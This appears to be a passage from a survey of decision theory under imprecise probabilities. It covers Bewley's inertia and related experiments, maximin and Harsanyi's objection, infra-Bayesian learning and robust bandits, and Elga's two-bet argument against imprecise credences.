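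Two farmers with the same information and aims can therefore go on sowing different crops. On the standard theory, their choices would usually imply that they assign different probabilities to rain and so should be willing to bet against each other. Bewley finds this implausible, since people who disagree about joint decisions rarely offer each other bets. His theory explains their reluctance, because a person with a wide range of probabilities accepts only bets that are favourable under all of them.

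Bewley thinks that when one cannot compare an option with the status quo, moving to it is as rational as staying put. But inertia has a practical benefit, because someone who accepts only changes that are better under every probability cannot make a series of swaps that leaves her worse off than when she started.

The status quo can be hard to identify. In the simplest of Bewley's three definitions, it is the plan a person was following when an option she had not thought possible became available. A farmer who has just arrived in the district may have no such plan, and then only maximality constrains his choice.

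### Experiments on inertia and incomplete preferences

Bewley's theory combines two claims about people, that they cannot rank some options and that they then keep what they have.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, tested the first claim with two urns of red and black balls. Participants chose which urn to draw from, and won €15 if they drew their own colour. One urn held an unknown mixture, and the other held a known mixture that went from all red to all black over 21 choices, five balls at a time. Each time, participants could instead say they were indifferent and let a random device choose the urn.

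Someone with a single probability for the unknown urn should be indifferent at most once, when the known urn offers the same chance of winning. About half of the participants used the random device more than once. Hardly anyone did so when a certain payment replaced the unknown urn, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. However, some people with complete preferences may like to randomise. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), the journal version, makes a more cautious claim and adds an experiment to distinguish between such explanations.

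In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people say directly that they could not rank two options. More than 1,300 people compared gambles, most of which depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, then paid participants according to what those estimates predicted they would choose in a further question, which gave them a reason to skip comparisons they could not make. In the main group, 39 per cent skipped at least one, but participants skipped only about 3 per cent of comparisons overall.

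Imprecise credences do not seem to be the main reason people skip comparisons. Of the participants who were sure of their probability for a verb, 36 per cent still skipped a comparison, as did 43 per cent of those who were unsure. The share who skipped one was also the same when Nielsen and Rigotti told people the exact probability. They infer that people are mostly unsure how much risk they want to take. In the farmer's problem, this would mean being less sure of the utilities than of the weather.

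Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, tested the second claim, about inertia. They asked 143 students to choose between pairs of gambles, then gave each student one of the gambles and asked whether she wanted to swap it. Each gamble's outcome depended on whether a chip drawn from a bag was white or black. For some gambles the students knew that the bag held 50 chips of each colour, and for others they did not know the mixture.

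Bewley's theory predicts that students would tend to keep a gamble they owned whenever at least one of the two bags had an unknown mixture. When exactly one bag was unknown, owning a gamble made students 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose it. Ownership had no significant effect when both mixtures were known, as the theory predicts, but it also had no significant effect when both were unknown, contrary to the theory. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that people may stick with what they have because the alternative is a different kind of thing, not because they lack a probability.

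Other experiments have found further causes of inertia. Sautua (2017), in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making*, concluded that indecision about unknown probabilities and the wish to avoid regret contribute equally to it. Dean (2008), in *Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets*, found that people sometimes keep the status quo to avoid a difficult decision, and do so more when they have many options than when they have few. Imprecise credences may therefore explain some inertia, but keeping the status quo is not enough to show that someone has them.

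### Whether a rule always leaves something to do

Every rule in the table of verdicts permits at least one act if there are finitely many acts and limits on how good or bad the outcomes can be. None of the rules therefore leaves someone who has to act without an option. Maximin, Γ-maximin, the midpoint rule and both forms of minimax regret give each act a single number, and a finite list of numbers always has a highest and a lowest. E-admissibility permits at least one act because, under any one probability in the credal set, some act has the highest expected utility.

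Maximality always permits at least one crop if the farmer has finitely many to choose from. He can start with any crop and switch whenever another is better under every probability. Each switch raises his expected utility under all of them, so he never returns to a crop he has left and must eventually stop. Maximality permits the crop he stops at, and so does interval dominance, since it permits everything that maximality does. The same argument applies to Bewley's rule, with the status quo as the starting point.

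The philosopher Henry Kyburg once proposed a stricter rule, which permits an act only if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the highest expected utility of every rival. No crop passes this test. The hardy crop comes closest, with a lowest expected utility of 8, but the dry-season crop's highest is 16. Bradley rejects the rule because it so often provides no guidance.

When there are infinitely many acts to choose from, there can be no permissible act even under the standard theory. If a person may name any whole number and receive that much utility, every choice is worse than some other, even though she is certain what each would bring. Troffaes proves that a permissible act exists under all his rules if the set of payoffs is compact, which means roughly that the payoffs have limits and the set includes them. Suppose a farmer is certain of rain and may sow any share of his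 field with the wet-season crop. His best choice is to sow the whole field. If he has to leave some land bare, but may leave as little as he likes, he has no best choice, because he could always sow a little more.

The rules also differ in how much the farmer must believe about the weather. For interval dominance, Γ-maximin and the midpoint rule, he needs only the lowest and highest expected utility of each crop. For maximality and Bewley's rule, he must also know whether one crop beats another at each probability, which he may not be able to work out from those figures alone. For E-admissibility, he must compare all the crops at once. Schervish and colleagues construct a case in which the verdict on an act depends on whether the credal set includes one particular probability function on its boundary.

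All the rules require beliefs about what each act would lead to in each state. If the farmer finds a sack of unlabelled seed, he cannot fill in its row of the table. He could treat each crop the seed might be as a separate state, but he would then need to believe that his list of possible crops was complete.

### Picking among permissible acts

Maximality leaves the farmer with three crops and E-admissibility leaves him with two, but he can sow only one. Philosophers call selecting an option without judging it better than the others "picking". Picking would be impossible if choosing an act required believing that it is at least as good as every alternative. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Bradley calls an act optimal if the agent judges it at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if the agent prefers no alternative to it. None of the farmer's crops is optimal, because none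 does at least as well as every other crop at every probability. But three are maximal, so he can sow any of them without acting against a preference.

Bewley defends such choices by distinguishing two senses of "rational". In the first, people are rational if they do the best they can for their own interests and values with the information they have. In the second, people are rational if everything they do maximises some preference. The first sense concerns only how people act when they have a preference, so if the farmer has none between the hardy crop and the dry-season crop, he can sow either without going against a preference. Bewley adds that even if the farmer expresses a strong preference for one of the crops, this does not contradict the theory, because it explains only some of his choices.

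The farmer can pick a crop by tossing a coin or by sowing what his neighbour sows. Neither method requires him to believe that the crop he picks is the best one. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also made choices when the researchers removed the option to skip comparisons in part of the experiment, but those choices were much less consistent. People were far more likely to choose in a circle, preferring one gamble to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. About a third of these inconsistencies arose because people couldn't rank the gambles or were indifferent between them.

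Picking does not imply that the permissible acts are equally good. Bradley compares a decision rule to a vegetarian who rejects every dish that contains meat but does not find the remaining dishes equally appealing. In one of his examples, a person who knows nothing about a coin's bias can bet £1 on heads at the next toss or on heads at each of the next ten tosses. The second bet also pays a small bonus, say a penny, whatever happens.

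Maximality and E-admissibility permit both bets, because the second is a penny better if the coin always lands heads or never does. But at intermediate probabilities of heads, the second bet's expected payoff can be about 69p lower. Most people would readily reject it, and minimax regret for credal sets excludes it. An agent should therefore consider whether she has any other reason to prefer one act before she picks from those that maximality permits.

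A person who dislikes picking could adopt a rule that ranks more pairs. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) proposes ranking one act above another if both its lowest and highest expected utilities are higher. The farmer would then rank the dry-season crop, with a range of 6 to 16, above the wet-season crop, with a range of 4 to 14. He still could not rank the dry-season crop against the hardy crop, which has a better minimum but a worse maximum.

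Another option is to count one act as at least as good as another if it is at least as good under at least one probability in the range. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) calls these justifiable preferences and notes that they rank every pair but are not always transitive. For example, the farmer's weak wet-season crop is at least as good as the hardy crop if p is 0.7, and the hardy crop is at least as good as the wet-season crop if p is 0.2. But the weak wet-season crop is not at least as good as the wet-season crop under any probability in the farmer's range.

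## What maximin assumes and where it fails to guide

Under some conditions, a person who follows maximin chooses exactly as someone with a particular credence would. Maximin still looks like the clearest case of choice without belief, because the farmer can apply it with no opinion about the weather.

### The least favourable probability

Suppose the farmer can divide his field between crops, and the value of each harvest is proportional to the area sown. If he sows a share s with the wet-season crop and the rest with the dry-season crop, he gets 20s in a wet season and 20(1 − s) in a dry one. The smaller amount is largest when s is one half, which gives him 10 in either season. Maximin therefore selects an even split rather than the hardy crop, which guarantees only 8. If he tossed a coin to choose between the seasonal crops, he might later want to ignore the result, but splitting the field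 avoids this problem.

A farmer who has a credence p in a wet season and maximises expected utility can expect 20p or 20(1 − p), whichever is larger. This maximum is lowest when p is 0.5, where it equals 10, and statisticians call 0.5 the least favourable probability for this reason. For a farmer with that credence, every division of the field between the seasonal crops has an expected utility of 10, so the even split is among the best choices for him too.

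The two tens agree because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. For a finite number of states and acts, if the agent can mix acts in any proportion:

highest utility that a mixture can guarantee = lowest value, over all probabilities, of the best expected utility

One half of the theorem is easy to prove, because if some act guarantees 10, the best act at any probability of rain has an expected utility of at least 10. The proof of the other half treats each act as a point on a graph, with its utility in a wet season on the horizontal axis and its utility in a dry season on the vertical axis. Mixing acts fills in the space between the points. No mixture yields more than 10 in both seasons, so a straight line separates the mixtures from the region where both utilities exceed 10. The slope of that line gives a probability of rain at which no act or mixture has a higher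 expected utility than the even split.

If the farmer must sow the whole field with one crop and cannot toss a coin to choose it, no available option lies between the points. The highest utility the farmer can guarantee is then only 8, while at every credence some crop has an expected utility of at least 10. This is why no credence makes sowing the hardy crop maximize expected utility.

A credence of 0.5 in rain would not explain why the farmer splits his field, since someone who held it could just as well sow the whole field with either crop. This weakens the objection that splitting the field reveals such a credence. The least favourable probability also depends on the payoffs. If the dry-season harvest doubles in value to 40, the maximin choice is to sow two thirds of the field with the wet-season crop, which guarantees 13⅓. The least favourable probability of rain rises from one half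 to two thirds, but the farmer's belief about rain should not change, because he has learned nothing about the weather.

### The list of states

Like the other rules, maximin requires beliefs about which states are possible and what each crop would yield in each state. To value a field divided between crops, the farmer also needs to know how much better one harvest is than another, not only which is better.

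The list of states matters most, because leaving a state off it has the same effect as being certain that the state will not occur. Suppose a plant disease would destroy the hardy crop but not affect the others. Once the farmer adds the disease to his table, the hardy crop's worst outcome is 0, like that of the two seasonal crops. If he must sow a single crop, maximin now selects the weak wet-season crop, because its worst outcome is 1. He gives up a harvest of 8 in any year without the disease, however rare the disease is. If he knew that the probability of the disease was at most one in a thousand, the hardy crop's lowest expected utility would be 7.992, and Γ-maximin would still select it.

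In practice, lists of possible states are usually incomplete. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate* traces the difficulty of many social decisions to this problem, since people often lack an adequate representation of what their acts might lead to. It discusses two criteria for such cases, maximin and the principle of insufficient reason, which treats the possibilities as equally likely. But applying either criterion requires a list of possibilities.

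The farmer could add a state for everything he has not thought of, but he would not know what to write in its column. If he leaves the state out, his guarantee of 8 holds only if nothing unforeseen happens. If he gives every crop the same entry, the worst harvest he can imagine, they all have the same worst outcome and maximin permits any of them.

### Harsanyi's objection

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society, without knowing what position they would have in it, would use maximin. In the best-known attack on maximin, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi replied that the rule leads to absurd decisions in ordinary life.

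In his example, a New Yorker is offered a tedious, badly paid job in the city and an excellent job in Chicago, but she would have to fly to Chicago. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of flying is death in a crash. Under maximin she should therefore stay, however much she wants the Chicago job and however unlikely a crash is. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

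Harsanyi argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement. As the probability of a crash approaches zero, the crash should matter less and less to the decision, but under maximin it has its full effect as long as it is possible.

The example depends on Harsanyi's passing assumption that the New Yorker has no chance of dying soon if she stays. Without it, the worst outcome of both jobs is death, and maximin does not favour either. Similarly, a pedestrian who stays at home might die in a fire. If she lists every possibility, maximin neither forbids her to cross the street nor helps her decide whether to do so.

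Critics of worst-case reasoning make this complaint more generally. Once the possibilities include everything that might happen, every option looks catastrophic, and the rule can only pick the one whose catastrophe is slightly less bad. Rawls broke ties between societies whose worst-off members fare equally well by comparing their second worst-off members. A person could compare second-worst outcomes in the same way, but if she lists fires, strokes and falling masonry as separate states, the second-worst outcome of each option is also death.

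### Restricting the set

Rawls thought maximin suited only situations in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little for gains above what they can guarantee, and have other options with outcomes they could hardly accept. The New Yorker's choice does not meet the first two conditions, because she has evidence about the safety of flying and cares a great deal about the better job.

Harsanyi answers that maximin is reasonable only where the option it recommends has the highest, or nearly the highest, expected utility. In those cases it adds nothing to the standard theory. But calculating expected utilities requires probabilities, which the chooser lacks under Rawls's first condition.

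The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends using a version of Rawls's conditions in environmental policy, adds that people should consider only realistic outcomes. This would stop far-fetched disasters from determining every choice, but it also requires people to judge which disasters are too unlikely to count.

Γ-maximin makes this judgement explicit. Suppose death is worth 0 to the New Yorker, the poor job 60 and the Chicago job 100. If q is the probability of a crash, the Chicago job has an expected utility of 100(1 − q), which is above 60 whenever q is below 0.4. If her credence in a crash runs from 0 to 1, the lowest expected utility of flying is 0, and she stays in New York. If it runs from 0 to 0.01, the lowest is 99, and she goes. She needs some belief about how likely a crash is, but it need not be a precise credence, since any upper limit below 0.4 would lead her to go.

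### Infra-Bayesianism

An agent can learn such limits from experience. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe. It gives each hypothesis an initial weight, its prior probability, and revises the weights as evidence comes in. The standard proofs that such an agent will learn to act well assume that one of its hypotheses is true. That assumption is doubtful for an agent whose world includes itself and other agents at least as complex, because no hypothesis simple enough for it to use could describe that world completely.

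Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. A hypothesis about a string of digits might state that every second digit is 0 and leave the rest open. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* represents what a hypothesis leaves open with a credal set, which contains all the probability functions compatible with the hypothesis.

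A hypothesis can leave out a lot and still guide action. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, describe hypotheses that predict something about only one recommended act in each situation. For the farmer, one might be that the hardy crop will yield at least 8 on average. This hypothesis allows the other crops to yield anything, so their lowest expected utility is 0. A farmer who accepts it therefore sows the hardy crop.

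When the agent has several hypotheses, it averages their worst cases:

value(A) = w₁ × lowest EU(A) under hypothesis 1 + w₂ × lowest EU(A) under hypothesis 2 + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are prior probabilities. The agent applies Γ-maximin within each hypothesis and takes a weighted average across hypotheses. It doesn't assign a precise probability to every event, but in this form it still assigns precise weights to its hypotheses.

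The theory is meant to guarantee that, if one of the hypotheses is true, the agent eventually does at least as well, on average, as the best worst case under that hypothesis. This is possible only for some collections of hypotheses, which researchers call learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example that is not learnable. In one environment, a certain first move leads to Heaven forever and any other leads to Hell. In a second environment, the results are reversed. No first move is good in both, and the agent cannot undo a mistake.

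Kosoy defends maximin by appeal to such guarantees. If a hypothesis is true, the agent can count on doing at least as well as the worst case it allows, but the best case may not happen. She has also investigated which other rules allow an agent to learn. Hurwicz's rule, which uses a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities, allows it. Any rule that never rates a wider set of possibilities below a narrower one it contains also seems to allow it, though such a rule in effect assumes that the environment will be favorable. Some other rules don't, including one that adds the worst cases for two different reward functions. Learnability therefore counts against some alternatives to maximin, but not all of them.

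### When no act matters

The complaint that every option looks catastrophic also has an answer in infra-Bayesianism. Suppose the farmer gives a weight of 0.05 to the hypothesis that volcanic ash will kill whatever he sows, and a weight of 0.95 to the hypothesis that there will be no ash and that the probability of a wet season is between 0.2 and 0.7.

| Crop | Lowest expected utility without ash | Value if ash has a weight of 0.05 | Lowest expected utility if the set includes certain ash |
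|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy crop | 8 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Dry-season crop | 6 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Wet-season crop | 4 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Weak wet-season crop | 3.2 | 3.04 | 0 |

When the ash hypothesis has a weight, it lowers every crop's value in the same proportion, so the farmer still sows the hardy crop. If he instead includes in a single credal set both his other probability functions and one that makes ash certain, that function gives every crop its lowest expected utility, 0, so all four crops are tied.

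A small difference between acts can make the second case worse than a tie. Suppose the farmer could eat his seed now, which would be worth 1 whether or not ash falls. With ash in the set, eating the seed has the highest worst case, so under maximin he eats it and gives up a harvest because of a disaster he may have no reason to expect. With a weight of 0.05 on ash, eating the seed is worth 1 and the hardy crop is worth 7.6.

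Kosoy makes a similar reply to the worry that one might always be about to have a stroke. An agent can have a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, learn that it is accurate, and plan accordingly. On her view, the agent should assume the worst only about what it cannot learn. But the agent must still decide which possibilities to weight and which to put in an unweighted set. As the farmer's case shows, that decision can change what the agent does.

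### Robust bandits

Researchers have studied these ideas most closely in bandit problems, named after slot machines. In each round, an agent chooses one of several "arms" and receives a reward. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives each arm a credal set that the agent does not know. After the agent chooses an arm, an imaginary adversary picks any probability function from that arm's set, and this function gives the probability of each outcome. Later papers call these problems robust bandits.

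Regret in this setting has a different meaning from the regret in the farmer's table:

regret after T rounds = T × V* − expected total reward

V* is the highest worst-case expected reward that any arm offers under the true hypothesis. Regret is measured against V*, not against the best arm for the probabilities the adversary actually chose, so it can be negative if the adversary doesn't choose the worst case.

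In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) examined whether a computer can learn this way in a reasonable time. In their main case, the possible arms form a ball in one or more dimensions, as do the possible outcomes, and rewards depend linearly on both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations limiting the average outcome of each arm.

Their learner keeps an estimate of which average outcomes each arm can produce. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, with a penalty for choosing a worst case that conflicts with the estimate. It plays the arm with the highest score until the results conflict too strongly with the estimate, then revises the estimate and chooses again. While the results fit the estimate, the arm's reward is close to its score. Results that conflict with it give the learner information, and the number of revisions grows only with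 the logarithm of T.

The learner's regret grows roughly as √T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average is about 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. No learner can do substantially better in the worst case. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a weaker bound of about T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

Small changes can make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex, the shape of the set of all probability functions over a finite list, or if the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. In these cases, finding the arm with the best worst case is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Maximin can therefore have a definite answer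 that the agent has no practical way of finding.

### Experiments with traps

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working infra-Bayesian agent for simple bandit problems. When they gave it only precise hypotheses, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in all four test environments.

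In one experiment, the first of two arms paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change in every round, so past rewards did not help predict later ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. This agent could fall short of the better arm by up to 0.3 per round, whereas one that always chose the first arm could fall short by up to 0.5. But a Bayesian who treated all the permitted probabilities as equally likely would also have chosen the second arm, as the paper points out.

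Another experiment included a trap. In each run, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of paying −1000, while in a "safe" world it did not. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent treated "safe" and "risky" as a set without weights, though it had ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more.

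The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret here is the difference between the reward from the best policy for the true world and the reward the agent got.

| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 | 9.6 | 4% |
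| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly mistaken prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution caused about a hundred times the median regret of the Bayesian agent.

Only a large mistake in the prior could cause this much harm. In a safe world, the better-paying arm is worth 0.4 more per pull. The regret figures suggest that in a risky world it is worth about 9.6 less. With those payoffs, a Bayesian who knew which arm paid more would avoid that arm if she put the probability of a risky world above 4 per cent. The experiment shows that worst-case reasoning protects an agent from a prior that is far too optimistic, but many ordinary priors would have protected the agent too.

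Aryal and colleagues note that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems without multi-step planning. They also report that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the first experiment, this happens because the agent is so cautious that it would keep choosing the second arm however often the first one gave the higher reward.

### Missing predictions as ignorance

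Wyeth and Hutter (2025) arrive at worst-case reasoning differently in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. Its hypotheses are computer programs that predict what it will observe. Some of these programs stop making predictions, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. A program might give a probability of 0.4 to each of two possible observations and leave the remaining 0.2 unassigned.

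On the usual interpretation, the missing 0.2 is the probability that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The program then corresponds to a credal set containing every way of distributing that probability among the possible futures. They evaluate acts with the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the lowest expected utility across the set. The agent therefore follows Γ-maximin.

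If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same values, because in the worst future the agent receives nothing more, just as if it had died. The values differ when every reward is positive. In one of the paper's examples, a safe act always gives a reward of 1, while a risky act gives 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the predictions. The first reward counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, and so on.

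Always taking the safe act is worth 1. If missing predictions mean death, always taking the risky act is worth only ⅔. If they mean ignorance, the worst future the agent considers is one in which it keeps receiving 1 forever, so the risky policy is worth 4⁄3 and the agent prefers it. Worst-case reasoning leads this agent to take more risk because it does not consider death a possible outcome.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating missing predictions as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. The agent could instead disregard programs that have stopped making predictions and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, as the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed. An agent that assumes the worst about the missing probability needs another reason to do so, such as wanting a guarantee.

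## Two bets in a row: Elga's argument for precise credences

An agent with imprecise credences can use any of several workable rules to make a single choice. The best-known argument against such credences concerns two choices in quick succession. Elga describes a pair of bets and argues that, although refusing both would be foolish, no acceptable rule for imprecise credences forbids it.

### The bets

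A bookmaker offers an agent bet A, then offers her bet B as soon as she has accepted or rejected A. Both bets depend on a proposition H, such as "It will rain tomorrow."

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A alone | Loses $10 | Wins $15 |
| Bet B alone | Wins $15 | Loses $10 |
| Both bets | Wins $5 | Wins $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming. Between them she learns nothing about H and does not change her mind about it. She cares only about money, and each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Elga's main premise is that she must take at least one bet, because refusing both leaves her $5 worse off than taking both, whether H is true or false. He does not say that she must take both, because someone nearly certain of H would do better with bet B alone.

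For an agent with a precise credence p in H, the expected utilities are:

EU(A) = 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

EU(B) = 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

Taking bet A is better than refusing it if p is below 0.6, and taking bet B is better than refusing it if p is above 0.4. Every credence meets at least one of these conditions, so an agent who maximises expected utility never refuses both bets.

Now suppose her credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected utility of bet A runs from −5 to 12.5, and bet B's runs from −7.5 to 10. Refusing a bet is worth 0, which lies inside both ranges. If she considers each bet by itself, E-admissibility and maximality permit her to refuse A and then refuse B. Γ-maximin requires her to refuse both, because each bet's lowest expected utility is below 0.

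A narrower range would not protect her, since the bookmaker can adjust the stakes. If her credence runs only from 0.49 to 0.51, he can offer two opposite bets, each of which wins her $101 or loses her $99. Each bet has an expected utility of −1 at one end of her range, but together they guarantee her $2.

### Elga's case against every rule

The argument runs as follows:

1. A rational agent who knows that both bets are coming takes at least one of them.
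2. If imprecise credences can be rational, some decision rule determines what a person may do, given those credences and her utilities.
3. An acceptable rule does not fix exact betting odds, as a precise credence would.
4. An acceptable rule makes the same demands on an agent in any two situations where her beliefs are the same and her options are alike in every respect she cares about.
5. No rule for imprecise credences satisfies 3 and 4 while forbidding her to refuse both bets.
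6. Therefore a perfectly rational agent has precise credences.

Premise 1 counts against permissive rules such as E-admissibility, at least when the agent applies them to one bet at a time. Elga admits he has no further argument for this premise, and asks readers to picture someone who turns down both bets. Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, considered a similar case and denied that a rational agent must use the same probability for every choice. Seidenfeld said that "cowards may be rational" in reply to a definition he had heard attributed to General George Marshall, that a coward is someone who would bet neither for nor against a proposition at odds of 1:2.

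Premise 3 counts against strict rules such as the midpoint rule. An agent who follows it treats her credence as 0.45, at which bet A is worth $3.75 and bet B is worth $1.25, so she takes both. But she must also put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. It would be strange for her evidence to support that exact price when it is too thin to support an exact credence.

Elga originally wrote that the midpoint rule makes people bet as if they had precise credences. Elga (2012) withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* after the philosopher Sarah Moss found a counterexample. The claim can fail when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose a farmer has no idea whether a season will be wet, dry or mixed, so his credence in each runs from 0 to 1. The midpoint rule values a $1 ticket on each kind of season at 50 cents. No precise credences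 would produce those prices, because the three probabilities would add up to 1.5, not 1.

Elga uses premise 4 against rules that take account of a whole series of choices. On one proposal, an agent who refuses bet A forms a plan to take bet B and then carries it out. On another, each refusal is rational by itself, but the sequence of two refusals is not. Both proposals forbid refusing the two bets in a row, but allow someone who is offered only bet B to take it or refuse it.

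To test them, Elga imagines Sally, who has a very imprecise credence in rain. In one situation, she has refused bet A and now considers bet B. In the other, the bookmaker never offered her bet A. Her beliefs about rain are the same in both situations, and so is the money she could win or lose, which is all she cares about. Yet under both proposals, she is open to criticism for refusing bet B only if she has already refused bet A.

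Some philosophers, including Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, deny premise 4 because people who keep to their plans often get more of what they want. Elga answers that if Sally does not mind breaking a plan, a rule against breaking plans is as arbitrary as a rule against breaking mirrors. He has a point, because once Sally has refused bet A, she can no longer get the certain $5, and refusing bet B would leave her better off than taking it if H is false.

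Another proposal is that acting narrows an agent's credences. Someone who refuses bet A would come to have a credence from 0.6 to 0.8, and would then take bet B. Elga objects that this changes her opinion without any new evidence. If her credence in rain permits her to wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, then on this proposal putting on the poncho would make her confident of rain, and putting on the jacket, of dry weather.

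### Looking ahead with Γ-maximin

If Sally's mistake was to refuse bet A, she might have avoided it by thinking about bet B beforehand. One way to do this is backward induction, in which an agent predicts what she would do at the last choice, then uses that prediction to make the choice before it.

Elga had claimed in a footnote that Γ-maximin often permits an agent to refuse both bets in sequence. In the errata, he retracts this too and credits Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with spotting the error. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the calculation for a credence from 0.1 to 0.8. The table gives the lowest expected utility of the agent's final position.

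| Decision about bet A | If she then takes B | If she then refuses B | What Γ-maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| She took A | 5 | −5 | Take B |
| She refused A | −7.5 | 0 | Refuse B |

The agent can predict that she will get a certain $5 if she takes bet A and nothing if she refuses it, so she takes A and then B. Elga concedes that Γ-maximin escapes his criticism, but he objects to the rule on other grounds, for example that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid information.

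Premise 5 is therefore false as it stands. Γ-maximin satisfies premise 4 because Sally refuses bet B whether she refused bet A or never had the chance to take it. An agent who has taken A does take B, but her situation is different because B now protects her against a loss. The rule also satisfies premise 3. Someone with an imprecise credence from 0.1 to 0.8 who follows it would neither buy nor sell a $1 ticket on H for 45 cents, whereas anyone with a precise credence would be willing to do at least one.

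In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also reject premise 5. They argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise credences can choose reasonably without those assumptions.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that foresight works for Γ-maximin whatever the agent's range. The proof assumes that she knows her own credences, expects them to stay the same, expects to choose rationally later, and will remember her first choice. Let a be the lowest probability of H in her credal set:

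- If a is above 0.4, bet B has a positive expected utility throughout her range, so she would take it even after refusing bet A.
- If a is 0.4 or less, refusing bet A has a lowest expected utility of at most 0, because under the probability a, neither taking nor refusing B would then be worth more than 0. Taking bet A has a lowest expected utility of at least 5, because she can follow it with B for a certain 5 and will refuse B only if that has a lowest expected utility above 5. She therefore takes bet A.

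Chandler also finds premise 1 poorly supported. The principle that nobody should choose an option that is worse in every state than another does not directly support it, because the agent never faces a single choice between both bets and neither.

### Looking ahead with a permissive rule

Backward induction is less useful to an agent who follows E-admissibility, because the rule leaves bet B optional whatever she did about bet A. She therefore cannot use the rule to predict whether she will take B, and the case for taking A depends on that prediction. If she expects to take B whether or not she takes A, she is comparing both bets with B alone, and B alone is better if p is above 0.6. If she expects to refuse B whether or not she takes A, she is comparing A alone with no bets, and refusing both is better if p is above 0.6. She has to choose between a certain $5 and nothing only if she expects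 to take B after taking A and refuse it after refusing A.

Chandler shows that E-admissibility can permit even an agent with foresight to refuse both bets. For example, suppose she expects to decide on bet B by tossing a coin, whether or not she takes bet A, and one function in her credal set gives H probability 1. Under that function, refusing bet A is worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.5, and taking it is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2.5. E-admissibility therefore permits her to refuse A, and will permit her to refuse B afterwards. Maximality and interval dominance also permit both refusals, since they permit whatever E-admissibility does.

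*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud 2013) solves the problem without requiring the agent to predict what she will do. The agent considers every sequence of choices still open to her. A sequence is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one function in her credal set. If some act guarantees an admissible sequence whichever permissible choices she makes later, she may not choose an act that could lead to an inadmissible sequence.

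For a credence from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A alone is best if p is below 0.4, both bets are best if p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and bet B alone is best if p is above 0.6. Refusing both is never best. If the agent takes A, she ends up with an admissible sequence whatever she does about B. If she refuses A, she might also refuse B, so she must take A, while B remains optional. The rule ignores her past choices, so it treats Sally's two situations alike. Sud proves that the rule always produces an admissible sequence when an agent faces a finite series of choices between two bets on the same proposition.

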